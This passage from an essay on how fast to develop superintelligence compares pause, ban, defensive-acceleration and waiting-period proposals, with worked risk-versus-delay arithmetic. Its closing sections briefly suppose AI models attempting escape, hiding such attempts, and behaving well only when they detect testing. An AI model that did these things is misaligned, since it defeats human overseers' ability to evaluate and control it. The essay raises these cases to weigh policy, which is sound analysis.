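In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and would require something like global surveillance. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build it than give up human control. They have evidently changed their minds about something, which is to their credit. But as Constantin points out, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Until they do, nobody can tell whether their proposal is timid, reckless or neither. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it comical that the head of a leading AI company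 wishes someone would slow AI down. OpenAI answers that cautious companies fall behind unless the rules bind everyone, and that its own pause in September had "a real competitive cost".

The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland and colleagues would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend, rather than predict, a deal they call "Plan A". In their story, the United States and China reach the deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public, so that countries can see what others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with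 the leaders. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the two governments would enforce the deal. Chip factories would sell only to licensed customers, inspectors would check that they did, and officials would trace existing chips through sales records. The project estimates that officials could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

Publishing all AI research might help governments trust each other, but it could also help anyone who wanted to secretly build a dangerous system with chips that inspectors had missed. A commenter on *AI 2040* objected that published research can't be taken back, and that people this uncertain should prefer plans they can correct later. This is the best objection to Plan A, because it shows that a plan to slow AI can itself carry an irreversible risk.

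Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. Their book suggests that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If they are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, banning it would not deprive patients of any benefits, because they would not live to receive them. But the ban would deprive patients of whatever safer AI systems could have done for them, and it would be hard to ban research into algorithms without affecting medical software. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Those people would first have to be born and grow up, so patients who are ill today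 could not expect to benefit.

| Policy | Restraint at present | What would change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Very little | A delay that clearly bought a lot of safety | People can learn from a failure only if they survive it |
| Fast development, then a short pause | Very little until a system is nearly ready | Safety tests during the pause | The system could escape before the pause |
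| Outside testing and waiting periods | 60 to 90 days between a strong new model and its use in AI research | A finding that AI can't be built safely | It would gain only a few months |
| Evolving capability limits | None until someone sets a limit | Proof of safeguards at each limit | It has no number, inspector or penalty |
| Early pause and international deal | A halt to AI research and development | The failure of talks with China | Published research can't be made secret again |
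| Worldwide ban | A halt to advanced AI and much research | Far more capable human researchers, after a long wait | It could outlast everyone now alive |

### Can defensive technology avoid the choice?

Some people hope to avoid the dispute about speed by asking which technologies should come first. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name differential technological development. Societies would try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up useful ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. The philosopher Toby Ord adopted the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that it may be easier to speed up protective technologies than to prevent dangerous ones.

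Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a middle course in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good, but thought AI was different from most inventions and that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He called his programme "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. It would speed up inventions that help people protect themselves without giving anyone much power to attack, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is harder to hack.

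Many technologies can be developed without choosing between caution and speed. Filtering the air in schools would reduce ordinary illness now and slow an engineered virus later, and it doesn't bring superintelligence any closer. A cautious person and an accelerationist could both support it. It is also a good answer to the charge that people who worry about AI have nothing to offer the sick.

It works less well for AI itself. A model that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether they want to repair the flaws or exploit them. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more profitable, which attracts more investment. Some protective research also needs the dangerous technology. Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because trying to learn about alignment from the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting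 on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from current models. He may be exaggerating the contrast, since governments could have used the time in 2023 to write laws and improve security, but safety researchers clearly learn from stronger systems.

The larger difficulty is getting defences ready in time. Speeding them up might be enough if superintelligence were thirty years away, but if it could arrive in two, most would come too late unless someone also slowed AI development. In January 2025 Buterin wrote that short timelines might call for more than defensive acceleration (d/acc), and suggested giving governments the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Supporters of d/acc therefore still have to decide when to use such a power.

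### A 1 percent risk and a 20 percent risk

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 1 percent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies launched it today, and Ben thinks there is a 20 percent chance. Both figures are far below the 97 percent limit in Bostrom's simplest model, so by that standard neither should want to give up superintelligence for ever, but they disagree about how long to wait.

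In this example, they agree about everything else. Each year of safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk, and each year of delay results in 24 million deaths, the high estimate for medicine. Their government proposes a three-year pause, which would result in 72 million deaths.

By Anna's figures, the pause would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.42 percent. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 47 million lives on average, fewer than would be lost to the delay. If she supported the pause anyway because catastrophe frightened her, that would be timid. By Ben's figures, the risk would fall from 20 percent to 8.4 percent, which saves about 950 million lives. But it would be reckless for him to go ahead after three years, because a fourth year would cut the risk by another 2.1 percentage points and save about 170 million lives, while 24 million would be lost to the delay.

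The best wait for each of them also depends on what the delay costs:

| Risk today | Best wait if a year costs 24 million lives | Best wait if a year costs 3.7 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Anna) | None | 6 years |
| 20% (Ben) | 10 years | 17 years |

Using the middle estimate for medicine, 3.7 million lives a year, even Anna should want a pause longer than three years. A ten-year delay like the one in Plan A is too long for her and too short for Ben. Evidence about drug trials should therefore affect Anna's opinion more than Ben's, because it determines whether she should wait at all.

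This calculation includes only people alive now and assumes safety research never runs out of easy problems. If a year's work removed only 1 percent of the remaining risk, Ben would lose more by waiting than he gained. He would then have to choose between accepting a risk of nearly 20 percent and giving up on superintelligence.

### Acting when the probability is disputed

A government has to act without knowing whether Anna's or Ben's estimate is right. At the high cost, Anna wants no delay and Ben wants ten years. A government that trusts them equally should put the risk at 10.5 percent, and the best wait at that risk is eight years, not the five years halfway between their preferences. If one of them has better reasons than the other, the best wait will be different.

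The first step in practical wisdom is to ask what the two numbers mean. Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. Anna may mean that the risk is 1 percent if companies test their models properly, and Ben may mean that it is 20 percent if they race. In that case they may agree about the risk in each scenario and disagree only about how companies will behave, which outside evaluators could check.

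If Anna and Ben really do disagree about the danger, a wise government would look for evidence of which of them is closer to the truth. A captain whose officers disagree about rocks ahead slows down and measures the depth rather than steering halfway between the courses they recommend. Anna and Ben could say beforehand what they expect when researchers test stronger models in secure conditions. Anna might expect escape attempts to become rarer as training improves, while Ben might expect the models to become better at hiding them. The government could then lengthen or shorten the delay according to the results. These results would be harder to trust than a depth measurement, though, because a capable model might mislead researchers by behaving well only when it detects that they are testing it.

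Some measures are worth taking before anyone knows the answer. If Amodei's waiting period delayed the benefits of AI by four months, it would lead to about 8 million deaths at the high estimate and 1.2 million at the middle one. At the high estimate, Anna should accept the waiting period if it removed a tenth of the risk she sees, and Ben should accept it if it removed a two-hundredth of the risk he sees. Preparing to trace chips and inspect data centres would harm patients even less, and it would let a government act quickly if Ben turned out to be right.

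Aristotle also gives advice for people who can't find the mean exactly. They should keep further from the worse extreme. They should also notice which mistake they are inclined to make and lean the other way, as people straighten a warped stick by bending it back. If a mistaken launch could kill everyone and a mistaken delay would lead to millions of deaths, most people should lean towards delay when they are unsure, though not for an unlimited time. People correcting for their own inclinations will lean in different directions. An executive whose fortune depends on the next model should distrust his confidence, while a researcher whose friends have all predicted doom for ten years should distrust her fear.

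People are bad at correcting their own biases, so there is reason to let others judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting him decide the pace. When Amodei called for slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A slower race could benefit the leading company. Amodei's plan partly meets this objection, because outsiders would test models and the government could block them. Suitable outsiders will be difficult to find, because many people who understand frontier AI well enough to judge it have worked for the companies or campaigned against them.
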